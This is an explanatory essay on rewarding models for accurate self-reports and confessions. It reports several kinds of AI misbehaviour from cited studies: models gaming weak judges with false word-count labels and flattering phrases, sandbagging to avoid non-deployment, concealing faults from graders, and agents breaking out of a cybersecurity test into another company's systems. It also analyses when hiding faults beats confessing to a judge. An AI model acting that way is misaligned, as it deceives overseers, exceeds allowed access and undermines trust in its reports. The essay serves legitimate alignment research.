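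The table shows average calibration, which is Zhang and colleagues' term for agreement with GPT-5.4. HelpSteer2 is a set of user requests with human-scored responses, and the other three are tests of open-ended requests.

| Test set | Qwen3-4B: untrained | First phase only | SEE | Llama-3-8B: untrained | First phase only | SEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 | 0.501 | 0.597 | 0.749 |
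| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.580 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.511 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 | 0.369 | 0.417 | 0.531 |

For Qwen on HelpSteer2, these figures correspond to an average error of about 1.8 points before training, 1.6 after the first phase alone and 1.3 after SEE. Agreement still reached 0.696 without any reinforcement learning. Choosing the training answers at random instead of evenly across scores lowered agreement by 0.009 to 0.024.

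Zhang and colleagues then had two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, score the same answers. On HelpSteer2, Qwen's agreement with Claude rose from 0.585 before training to 0.670 after SEE, and its agreement with Gemini rose from 0.651 to 0.709. SEE also came first with both judges on the other three test sets. Qwen had evidently learned more than GPT-5.4's own scoring habits, though it may have learned habits that all three judges share.

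Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences as small as the one for random selection could be due to chance. Testing on four sets of prompts doesn't rule this out, because all four tests used the same trained model. The large gap between SEE and the untrained model is more likely to be real, since it appears in both model families.

### What a constant guess would earn

A model can agree fairly well with a judge by reporting the judge's usual scores, without looking at its own text. Zhang and colleagues compare their untrained model with random guessing, which is a much easier baseline to beat.

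The score a constant guess would get can be estimated from the human ratings in HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people rate about 21,000 responses on the same five attributes, from 0 to 4. GPT-5.4's instructions describe its scale as these ratings doubled, which gives the following:

| Attribute | Average score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 5.7 | 2.5 |
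| Correctness | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Coherence | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Complexity | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Verbosity | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Always guessing the average score gives a mean absolute error no larger than the standard deviation. The five standard deviations average 1.86, so a constant guess would get an agreement of at least (1 − 1.86/9)², or 0.63, and about 0.70 if the scores followed a bell curve. Random digits would get about 0.44.

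The untrained Qwen's 0.632 is therefore well above chance but no better than a constant guess. Untrained Llama's 0.380 and 0.369 on the two hardest sets are below the estimate for random digits. These comparisons are rough, because the ratings come from people and concern other models' responses, and GPT-5.4's scores for Qwen and Llama may vary more or less than those ratings do. Still, the comparisons leave little support for the claim that the models had this ability before training.

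The top-five measure has a similar problem. GPT-5.4's score was among the untrained Qwen's five most probable digits 77% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues compare with 50% for five digits picked at random. Again assuming a bell curve, with the spreads in the table, a fixed list of the five digits around each average would contain about 82% of scores.

Two of the published examples also look like a constant guess. In one, the untrained model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. In the other, it advised a user whose flashcard program kept crashing to clear the browser's cookies. The model gave itself 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2 both times, and GPT-5.4 gave both answers a 2 for helpfulness.

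After SEE, the model described the rifle correctly and again gave itself 8s for the first three attributes, which now nearly matched the judge's 8, 9 and 9. The scores were closer because the answer had improved, since the model's self-report had hardly changed. The second example is better evidence that the model learned to predict the judge's scores. The trained model's advice on the crashing program was mediocre, and it gave itself 5 for both helpfulness and correctness, close to the judge's 5 and 4.

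Better answers can't explain the whole rise in agreement. The quality of Qwen's answers on the three open-ended test sets rose by no more than 0.007, while agreement rose by 0.044 to 0.105. Zhang and colleagues also plot agreement against the judge's score. The untrained model does worst when the judge's score is very high or very low, as it would if it always guessed near the middle, while the SEE-trained model does well across the range. SEE therefore seems to have taught the model to distinguish good texts from bad ones. It is unclear how much SEE beats a constant guess, but giving every text the same five scores and measuring the agreement could settle this.

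Telling a model its usual grades can make it much better at predicting a judge's grade for its answer. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would call their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Small models often did no better than chance. The researchers then gave each model a report card with its most common grade on each of five sets of questions, such as medical diagnosis or competition mathematics. This raised accuracy by up to 55 percentage points, averaged across the sets. With the report card, a model only had to recognise the type of question and repeat its usual grade. Training the models to predict their grades worked about as well, and it helped most where a model nearly always got the same grade.

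### What the agreement formula rewards

Zhang and colleagues square the agreement term. They argue that a linear reward lets a model earn most of the credit by predicting scores near the judge's average, and that squaring penalizes large errors more.

Squaring the agreement penalizes large errors less, relative to small ones, than a linear reward would. If the model is off by one point on every attribute, the squared agreement falls from 1 to (8/9)², a loss of 0.210. If it is off by four, the squared agreement falls to (5/9)², a loss of 0.691. The second loss is 3.3 times the first. It would be 4 times the first under a linear reward, and 16 times under a reward that squares the error itself, as the Brier score does.

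The formula does discourage safe middle scores, but for a different reason. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give a text 2 or 8 on every attribute, and the model can't tell which. If the model reports 5, it is always off by three points and its reward is (6/9)², or 0.444. If it reports 8, its reward is 1 half the time and (3/9)², or 0.111, the other half, for a higher average of 0.556.

| Reward for an error of e points | Reporting 5 | Reporting 8 | Cost of a four-point error relative to a one-point error |
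| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: 1 − e/9 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 4 |
| SEE: (1 − e/9)² | 0.444 | 0.556 | 3.3 |
| Squared error: 1 − (e/9)² | 0.889 | 0.778 | 16 |

Statisticians have studied this choice for forecasts in general. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that a forecaster scored by squared error does best to report the average of the possible outcomes, while one scored by absolute error does best to report the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) says that only one family of formulas, the Bregman functions, makes the average the best report. Squared error belongs to this family, but the example shows that SEE's formula does not.

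The difference matters when a model is usually right but sometimes far off. If the judge gives a score of 8 in 60% of cases and 3 in the rest, the average score is 6. Under SEE's formula, reporting 8 earns an average reward of 0.68, and reporting 6 earns 0.54. A model that maximizes this reward would always report 8 and overrate its texts by two points on average. It would also score well in the evaluation, because Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with the same formula.

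The incentive is often weak. Agreement depends on the average error over five attributes. If the model is sure of four and unsure only whether the fifth will be 2 or 8, reporting 5 earns 0.871 and reporting 8 earns 0.876. The formula is more misleading when the scores are correlated, as they are if a factual error lowers both helpfulness and correctness. In HelpSteer2, the human scores for those two attributes had a correlation of 0.94.

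SEE's second phase instead trains the model to make the judge's actual digit more probable, which works like a logarithmic scoring rule. A model that can't tell whether the judge will give 2 or 8 would learn to assign each a probability of one half. A program with access to these probabilities could calculate the average, 5, even though the model would write either 2 or 8. The probabilities would be somewhat distorted, however, because rare scores appear more often in the training examples than the judge normally gives them.

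### Rewarding each part separately

In SEE's first phase, the whole response shares one reward, so the agreement term also affects how the model writes the letter. The model can get a higher reward for a worse letter whose scores it can predict, as it can when it is rewarded for predicting a letter's share of correct facts.

Suppose a plain letter is certain to get 6 on the three quality attributes, and the model predicts all five scores exactly. The model's reward is 0.7 × 6/9 + 0.3, or 0.77. A more ambitious letter is equally likely to get 9 or 4 on those attributes, an average of 6.5, and the model can't tell which it will get. The model's highest expected reward for that letter is 0.72.

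There is less danger that the model will write a useless text and truthfully give it zeros. Such a text would earn 0.3 from agreement alone. An answer with the untrained Llama's average quality (0.33) and agreement (0.38) on Arena-Hard earns about 0.34. Trying to answer well therefore still earns slightly more there, but it might not on harder prompts.

A developer can avoid both problems by giving the answer and the report separate rewards. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, did this in a system that detects whether a person or an AI wrote a document. The system, a fine-tuned version of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, copies out the document and marks suspicious passages. For each passage, it writes a label ("AI" or "human"), an explanation, and a score from 0 to 1 for the strength of the evidence. A separate judge, Grok-4.1-Fast, rates how credible each explanation is on the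 same scale. The main parts of the output have different rewards:

| Part of the output | What determines its reward |
| --- | --- |
| Copied document | No reward |
| Formatting marks | A small fixed bonus |
| Label | Whether it is right, weighted by the judge's credibility rating |
| Explanation | The credibility rating, adjusted for length and repetition |
| Score | 1 minus the gap between the score and the credibility rating |

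Training with a single reward for the whole response had failed. The system often made trivial copying mistakes, such as dropping a comma, and the resulting reward of zero penalized every token, including thousands of correct ones. The output soon collapsed into repeated formatting marks or rewritten versions of the document. Separate rewards let training penalize a poor explanation while reinforcing a correct label in the same response.

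This arrangement also keeps an explanation from earning extra reward for being easy to score, because the reward for a matching score reaches only the score tokens. However, the scoring reward is linear, so it favours predicting the median of the possible ratings over the average. Creo and Ranganath evaluated the system's detection accuracy and its explanations, but their results do not show how closely its scores came to match the judge's.

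When there is an answer key, other researchers have used separate training signals for the answer and the model's prediction about it. In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models* (2025), the model writes an answer, assesses it and predicts the reward a fixed rule will give it. A separate reward term depends on how accurate the prediction is. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) goes further and adjusts the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for its distance from a target.

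That distance is also linear, which would normally push confidence towards 0% or 100%. The target weakens this push because it combines whether the answer is correct with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. If five of eight attempts are correct and only the share counts, the target is 62.5% for all eight.

A similar approach might work with an inconsistent judge. If the judge sometimes gives the same letter a 2 and sometimes an 8, a developer could have it score the letter many times and use the average as the target. The best report would then be about 5, even under a linear reward. Averaging would not help if the judge were consistent and the model couldn't tell a good letter from a bad one.

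### Agreeing with a mistaken judge

A reward for agreeing with a judge is only as reliable as the judge. During training, Creo and Ranganath's system began to end its explanations with "this is a very common strong AI sign". The phrase added no evidence, but the judge rated explanations as more credible when they included it. The system also claimed experience it didn't have, such as having seen the author's punctuation in other texts. Creo and Ranganath had to rewrite the judge's instructions so that the judge ignored claims it couldn't check.

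The reward for matching scores would have made this worse, because a system earns more of it by predicting the judge's mistakes. Suppose an explanation deserves 0.4, but the added phrase persuades the judge to give it 0.7. A system that honestly reports 0.4 earns a matching reward of 0.7, while one that reports 0.7 earns 1.

SEE has the same weakness. In Contreras's study, the judges' verbosity ratings closely followed word count, so a model that learns to predict such ratings may be learning to report length. Testing the model against another judge whose ratings also follow length would not reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues did not have people rate the answers, and they acknowledge that the scores may reflect the judges' biases. They also warn that training a model to anticipate an evaluator could help it game automated oversight.

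Human ratings would be a more reliable check on some qualities than on others. HelpSteer2 measured agreement between pairs of raters with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, even after Wang and colleagues discarded about half of the ratings, partly for disagreement. A model that predicts a judge's complexity score exactly may therefore be matching an opinion that many people don't share.

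A developer could correct the judge before using it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) adapted a model with about 27 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a mathematical answer is right. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 answers known to be right or wrong, then used them as rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% it reached when trained with the answer key. Training with a random reward added only 0.65 points.

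While Qwen trained, the corrected judge's calibration error on Qwen's answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. If a model learned to match probabilities like these, its reports would be close to the truth as well as to the judge. But the corrected judge was still overconfident on problems that Qwen usually failed, where it gave answers a 28% chance of being right on average and only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen only to answer problems, so the effect on self-reports is untested. Correcting a judge of attributes such as tone would also require human ratings.

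### Replacing the judge with a counter

No published experiment seems to have rewarded a model for correctly reporting the word count of its text, so the following setup is hypothetical. The model would write a text and report its word count, a program would count the words, and the reward would shrink as the difference between the two counts grew. The program has no preferences for the model to appeal to, and it always returns the same count for the same text.

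The model could still change the letter to suit the report. Estimates tend to be off by more words on longer texts, so a penalty for each word of error would encourage it to write less. Dividing the error by the length removes that incentive. The model might also write in a pattern that is easy to count, such as twenty lines of ten words each, or make every letter the same length and report that length. Applying the reward only to the reported number, as Creo and Ranganath did with their scores, would remove the incentive to do either.

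A word-counting program has quirks too, such as treating a hyphenated compound as one word. A model that learns this convention would report the program's count, which may differ from a reader's. This is mostly harmless for word counts, but it would matter more with a readability formula, which can rate a text as easy even when it makes no sense.

### Replacing the judge with an embedding

When the self-report is a description in words, an embedding could serve as the target. The model writes the letter and describes it, a program embeds both, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Researchers have not tested this exact reward, but several experiments with similar rewards show what can go wrong.

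A vague description could earn a good part of the reward. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that try to recover language from brain recordings, found that fixed sentences unrelated to the recording still scored fairly well on an embedding-based measure. "A polite letter about a problem with a home" would likewise be fairly close to many letters to landlords. A developer could reduce this problem by subtracting the description's average cosine similarity with other letters, so that the reward depends on what distinguishes this letter from the others.

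Even then, an embedding would often miss wrong details. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compared seven ways of scoring the similarity of two instructions for use in a reward. Simple word overlap worked best. Embeddings can place different details close together, and the paper gives "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as an example. However, if word overlap were used to reward descriptions, a model could maximize it by copying the letter.

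The model could also make its text easier to describe. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a model had to write scientific abstracts that matched a list of attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of data. Another model checked each attribute separately. After training, the model wrote a single sentence that mentioned every attribute and scored 8 out of 8, but was not a proper abstract. The attributes came first in that experiment, whereas a self-report comes after the text. But a reward for agreement is the same whether the model changes its report to fit the text or its text to fit the report, so a model trained with one might write a letter that is little more than its own description.

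Models can also learn to exploit the measure used to score their reports. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model named the emotions it recognised, and the reward compared its list with the correct labels. The measure ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and might produce a match. The model learned to write long lists of emotions, and the researchers had to add a penalty for length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for criticisms that resembled those written by people. At first the reward measured how many of the human criticisms the model covered, and the model wrote far too many criticisms. A stricter measure worked until the model began to repeat the same criticism.

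The closest experiments concern descriptions of a model's internal activity. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. One describes in words a list of numbers taken from inside a network, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), both train on the same reward, which is 0 if the rebuilt list points in the same direction as the original, −2 if it is at right angles and −4 if it points the opposite way.

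A description can be false even when the reconstruction from it succeeds. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) changed claims in such descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. In some cases, the reconstruction depended on the wording of a claim even though the claim was false. The two models train together, so they can come to use words in ways a human reader would not understand.

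A fixed embedding model can't develop a private code with the model that writes the descriptions, but the describing model could still learn which words affect the cosine most. A second embedding model, not used in training, can test for this by scoring the same descriptions. If the cosine rises only with the first embedding model, the describing model has learned the quirks of that embedding. This test would miss faults that most embedding models share, such as their weakness on negation.

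A developer can also require a description to meet a condition before it gets any reward. *DP-RFT* (2026) used embedding similarity as a reward to train a model to write texts resembling a private collection. Unrelated documents, especially long ones, can have similar embeddings, so the reward was zero unless the text also followed its prompt closely enough. For the boiler letter, the condition could be that a judge finds no false statement in the description. The judge would then have to notice if the description mentioned a threat of legal action that wasn't in the letter.

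## Can a model be rewarded for admitting faults?

If admitting to cheating on a task would lower a model's reward, the model has an incentive to hide it. A developer can remove that incentive by asking for a second output after the answer and rewarding it only for honesty. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way in 2025 and calls the second output a confession. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect the method to work and compare confessions before and after training.

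### A second output with its own reward

For the boiler letter, the method would go as follows:

1. The model writes the letter.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not from the tenant, asks for a report on the letter.
3. The model lists everything the letter should have done, including what the tenant left unsaid. The list might contain the 200-word limit, the ban on legal threats and the expectation that the repair deadline is real.
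4. For each item, the model states whether the letter complied and explains why.
5. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls, such as whether "I will have to consider my options" counts as a threat.
6. A judge scores the report for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the compliance analysis and the coverage of the uncertainties.
7. Training applies this score only to the report.

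If the letter has 212 words and the model admits this in its report, the report earns a high reward and the letter's reward stays the same. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the ML Safety Newsletter's summary of the research, adds that OpenAI used 25% of the samples to train confessions and did not use those samples to train the task.

Barak and colleagues compare the confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad answer. The method therefore does nothing to discourage bad answers, and OpenAI presents it as a way to reveal faults, not to prevent them. Lowering the answer's reward whenever the confession reveals a fault would give the model a reason to hide faults again. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training favours models that conceal their faults as well as models that have none.

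### How many faults go unconfessed?

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks unlike its training and designed to provoke faults, such as breaking instructions, cheating on tests and hallucinating (making up facts). Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all answers, so it doesn't measure what share of faulty answers went unconfessed. If half of the answers were faulty, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of them, but if only a tenth were faulty, it would have failed to confess 44%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, another summary of the research, reports that when the model had misbehaved, it confessed at least half of the time in 11 of 12 tests, so it confessed less than half of the time in the other.

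The same summary breaks down the results of five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, and the summary does not account for the rest. Among the answers in the table, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the answers that had none.

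### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

A model could try to deceive the judge that scores its confession. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that deceiving the judge is usually harder than telling the truth.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It has a 10% chance of solving the problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them is the better way to earn the reward for the answer. The model is then asked to report whether it tricked the tests. Suppose it could deny the trick and get away with it half the time, because the judge is no harder to fool than the tests. It could also admit the trick and point to the lines of code that perform it. If the judge accepts this admission more than half the time, the model earns more on average by admitting the trick than by denying it.

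A model that knowingly did something wrong can easily describe it, and a judge can check one stated fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for every possible fault. Barak and colleagues therefore expect the method to work best on the most blatant misconduct, where the evidence is clearest.

In general, the reward favours honesty about a fault if

P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

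This is an assumption about the judge, and it can fail. A change of judge or task can reverse the inequality, so there is no proof for confessions like the one for the Brier score.

If a fault is subtle, the incentive to admit it could reverse. Suppose a judge would notice an unmentioned fault only 5% of the time, but would misunderstand or reject a true explanation of it 20% of the time. A report that omits the fault would then succeed 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a report that admits it, so training would favour the omission. The model could still appear thorough by listing several trivial faults instead.

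A developer could give the judge more computation or tools so that it finds more of the faults that a confession omits. Extra reward for admitting serious faults would also help, though it could encourage a model to admit ones it did not commit.

### A judge that can't count words

OpenAI tested the argument by using a deliberately weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, which is difficult because language models count words poorly. The judge was also bad at counting.

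In one example, the prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. In the published translation, a sentence about tennis labeled "(12)" has 20 words, although the count in the original language may differ.

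During training, the model used such tricks more often, and the weak judge detected fewer of the failures. The judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's scores fell. But the confessions, scored by the same weak judge, became more accurate. By the end of training, the model confessed nearly every time it had missed the word counts. In its confession about the chef's letter, it reported that it had not alternated the sentence lengths, even though it had labelled each sentence.

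The confessions were also highly accurate when the model had met the word counts, and more accurate than the judge's own verdicts. Barak and colleagues therefore rule out that the model always confessed to failure, which would also have scored nearly 100% on the faulty answers.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the reward for honesty, because neither post reports a training run on the same task with the same weak judge but without confessions. A model that learns to add false labels might become better at recognising them even without that reward.

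The fault in this experiment is also easy to report. A model doesn't need an exact count to report that it probably missed a series of exact word-count targets, and any reader can confirm this by counting the words. The experiment is good evidence that a judge too weak to score answers can still be strong enough to train confessions about them, but it doesn't test faults that are hard to see even after someone points them out.

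### Confessions before and after training

Barak and colleagues later examined how training changes what a confession contains. They used a newer and somewhat better training run, so its results do not correspond exactly to those in OpenAI's first post. In each test, a separate judge received a definition of one kind of bad behaviour and sorted the confessions into five categories. The table applies the categories to a boiler letter that breaks its 200-word limit:

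| Category | What the confession might contain |
| --- | --- |
| Fault reported as a failed objective | "The letter should have fewer than 200 words. It has 212, so it did not comply." |
| Fault mentioned elsewhere | Under uncertainties: "I let the letter run to 212 words to fit in the deadline." |
| Unsure | "I can't tell whether the letter is under 200 words." |
| Fault not mentioned | Only comments on tone and legal threats |
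| Fault denied | "The letter is within the limit." |

When a fault occurred, only the first category counts as a good confession. When none occurred, either of the last two is correct.

Training made little difference to confessions about good answers. In most of those cases, the untrained model already denied that the answer had the fault or didn't mention it. For faulty answers, training made the model much more likely to report the fault as a failed objective, and the clearest decline was in confessions in which the model expressed uncertainty.

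A shift from "unsure" to "failed" is useful to readers of the reports. But it suggests that training mainly made the model more thorough or decisive, since a model that calls itself unsure has not denied anything. To show that training makes a dishonest model honest, OpenAI would need tests in which the model regularly denies its faults before this training.

#### Deliberate underperformance

Results on one test, for sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), seemed to get worse with training. The model's prompt included the information that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that score. After training, fewer of its confessions reported this as a failed objective.

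Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it did so to avoid the consequence of a high score. These confessions would have passed if the judge's definition had been "submitted wrong answers".

This makes the decline look less like growing dishonesty, but the missing reason is important. A developer who reads only that some answers were wrong would conclude that the model can't answer correctly, which is the impression sandbagging creates. It is also hard to know whether the model could have given its reason accurately. Researchers can check that answers are wrong by looking at them, but checking the reason takes an experiment, such as removing the 50% rule and seeing whether the score rises.

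#### Confusion and misconduct

The model confessed to intentional misconduct more reliably than to honest mistakes. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake.

This fits the argument about the easiest path, because a model can't offer evidence of a fault it hasn't noticed. It also limits how much a confession would help the tenant. If the model put a false word count under the letter, it would probably confess to it. If it wrote the wrong repair deadline and nothing in its processing marked the date as doubtful, it would list the deadline as correct in its confession. A calibrated confidence would be more useful for such errors, because a tenant who saw a figure of 60% would know that the model's deadlines are often wrong, even though the figure wouldn't identify a particular mistake.

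### When the judge doesn't know the truth

In confession training, a judge reads the model's account and decides whether it is accurate. The judge has no answer key, so it may reward an account that is convincing but inaccurate.

OpenAI replies that an answer key would make confessions unnecessary, because a developer who knew that an answer broke a rule could penalise the answer directly. Without an answer key, developers can also add confession training to any task on which they already train a model, whereas methods that need known faults work only on specially built examples. Barak and colleagues hope this will let work on honesty grow along with work on capability.

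A reader commenting on the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues raised a harder objection. A model may do something wrong that people would struggle to notice, then report what a person would conclude from a quick look at the result. In the boiler letter example, the model might report that the deadline "follows from housing law", which is what most readers would assume. To catch this, the judge would have to look up the law, which is no easier than checking the letter itself. Researchers call the broader problem of getting a model to report what it knows, rather than what its evaluators would believe, "eliciting latent knowledge".

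The same reader expects confessions to help with current models and blatant cheating, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements will succeed. Another reader replies that this could stay hard to predict, because a truthful model only has to know what it did, while a model that imitates its evaluator has to guess how the evaluator works and may guess wrong if the training situations vary enough.

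Both positions are consistent with the word-count result, where the evidence was easy to see once the model had pointed it out. They differ on subtler faults, for which OpenAI's experiments provide little evidence.

### Admitting faults that did not happen

The argument about the easiest path concerns faulty answers. For good answers, a second condition has to hold:

P(judge accepts a true claim of compliance) > P(judge accepts a false admission)

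A judge that readily believes any admission fails this condition. If it accepts false admissions 85% of the time and true claims of compliance 80% of the time, a model gets more reward by inventing a fault. Requiring evidence should prevent some of this, since a model that didn't trick a test has no lines of code to point to. But a vague admission, such as "the tone may be too stern for a first letter", needs no such evidence and is hard to refute.

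The word-count experiment showed no sign of such over-confession, but in the hallucination tests the model falsely confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it had not hallucinated. Some of these confessions may have been reasonable doubts about claims that turned out to be true, and a test that classifies every confession as either "admitted" or "not admitted" counts such doubts as errors.

False confessions become a bigger problem when faults are rare. The hallucination tests used questions that led the model to make up a fact almost half the time. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 everyday answers contain a made-up fact, and that the model confesses at the same rates as in the tests. It would confess correctly for about 47 of the 50, and falsely for about 196 of the other 950. About four out of five confessions would be false, and people might stop reading them.

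A confession can also be detailed and completely wrong. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained models to imitate others with deliberately implanted faults, then asked them about their goals. A control model, trained to imitate a harmless one, also gave a specific and alarming confession. It claimed goals such as increasing users' engagement and collecting data, which matched no implanted fault, and the question largely determined the details. These models had not been through OpenAI's confession training, so the example doesn't show how often that method produces false confessions, but it does show that a vivid admission is weak evidence without something to check it against.

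OpenAI's form reduces this risk by asking about one answer instead of a model's general goals. A judge can check the claim "the letter exceeds 200 words" against the letter, but has no such text for checking "I want users to depend on me".

### Faults that nobody asked about

A confession has a fixed form that covers objectives, compliance and uncertainties. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might fill in this form honestly and still leave out a fault the developer did not think to ask about. It helps that the model lists the objectives itself, but it may omit an objective for the same reason it neglected that objective in its answer.

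OpenAI sees a model's written reasoning as a complement to confessions. Developers can read that reasoning, or have another model monitor it, for signs of misconduct. It has no fixed form and may mention things that no one anticipated. Confessions have the advantage of an explicit reward for honesty, and OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning.

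In a first comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession, the written reasoning or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some the confession improved its results. Many of the tests were about whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, which the confession form doesn't cover, so the comparison partly shows the weakness of a fixed form. Barak and colleagues think cheating on tests would be a better subject for future comparisons.

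### One set of weights for the answer and the report

OpenAI rewards the confession separately from the answer, but the same weights produce both, so training either one can change the other. In the SEE experiments, training only the self-scores still lowered the measured quality of the answers. Similarly, a model that learns to conceal things in its main task could also start concealing them in its confessions.

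Barak and colleagues see the shared weights as an advantage. While writing the confession, the model can draw on the internal activity from when it wrote the answer, including anything missing from its written reasoning. They had not yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate than reports on another model's answers. Comparisons with outside observers so far suggest that any advantage would be small for most attributes, though a model that cheated deliberately may have more to reveal than one reporting on its tone.

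A model's honesty could also depend on what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training some versions of an OpenAI model to believe that their grader rewarded finishing the task, and others to believe that it rewarded honesty. In a coding task where the model could break a promise to get the work done, a version from late in reinforcement learning broke it in 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The belief made much less difference to a version from early in training.

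A request for a confession clearly signals that honesty will be rewarded, so a model like the late version might confess reliably. But it might do so only while it expected honesty to be rewarded. If it came to expect a better outcome from reporting no faults, such as being deployed, it could start omitting faults from its confessions.

#### A separate reviewer inside the model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by giving the reviewer its own small set of added weights, called an adapter. The adapter stays off while the model answers, so training the adapter can't affect the answer. A program then switches the adapter on, and the model reviews what it has just written and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

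They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B built for audits. Its training had taught it to exploit invented biases in a reward, such as a supposed preference for answers that mention a country's population, and never to admit it. This is the kind of test missing from OpenAI's posts, because the model denies its faults unless something changes. Half of the answers in the test exploited a bias:

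| Reviewer | Faulty answers caught | Clean answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The audited model, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| The original Llama-3.3-70B, as an outside reader | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The audited model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The gap of about 50 points between the last two rows combines two effects. The audited model had information about the invented biases, and its adapter had also been trained on thousands of example reviews, while the outside reader had only a prompt. Giving the outside reader the same training would separate the two effects. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, and they report each reviewer's result from the best of two to four prompts.

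The written reviews are better evidence of private knowledge. In some, the model named the invented bias and explained that it had included a population figure because its reward favoured such figures. An outside reader could not have known this. The model probably knew about the bias from its training and not from a memory of writing that particular answer, so it might have recognised the same bias in someone else's text.

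Another result supports the same conclusion. In some versions, Dietz and colleagues kept the adapter off while the model reread its answer, so the reviewer would receive the internal activity exactly as the model had first produced it. If that activity contained the crucial evidence, these versions should have done at least as well. Instead, average accuracy on faulty and clean answers fell from 96% to 85% or 87%, depending on the training examples. The adapter may need to be active during rereading to bring out the relevant signs.

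A separate adapter keeps the report from affecting the answer, but it does not guarantee that the report is truthful. The adapter was trained on reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could have learned any mistakes in them.

### Replications and use in 2026

Independent replications of OpenAI's results appear to be few, informal and limited to small models. Small models may not discover a trick such as the false word counts on their own. If the researcher's prompt asks for the counts, a wrong count may be a simple error, and the model would then be confessing to a mistake rather than a deliberate deception.

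OpenAI described its experiments as a proof of concept with limited computation and data, and planned to test confessions at a larger scale. It does not seem to have announced that any released model uses them. Its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra calls for related tools that would audit models in ways that go beyond reading their reasoning. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

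Another way to reward admissions is closer to being used. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI is responding by expanding its graders so that a model can also earn reward for correctly pointing out that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping without causing harm.

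Hochberg uses a mathematical model to work out when such a reward beats hidden cheating. An agent that gives a task a probability w of being unsolvable can expect:

- from honest work: (1 − w)(1 − e), where e is the cost of the effort
- from hidden cheating: 1 − d − c, where d is the chance that a monitor catches it and c the total cost of cheating and hiding it
- from reporting the task as unsolvable: r × [1 − s(1 − w)], where r is the payment for a report and s the share of reports that the developer checks, paying nothing for false ones

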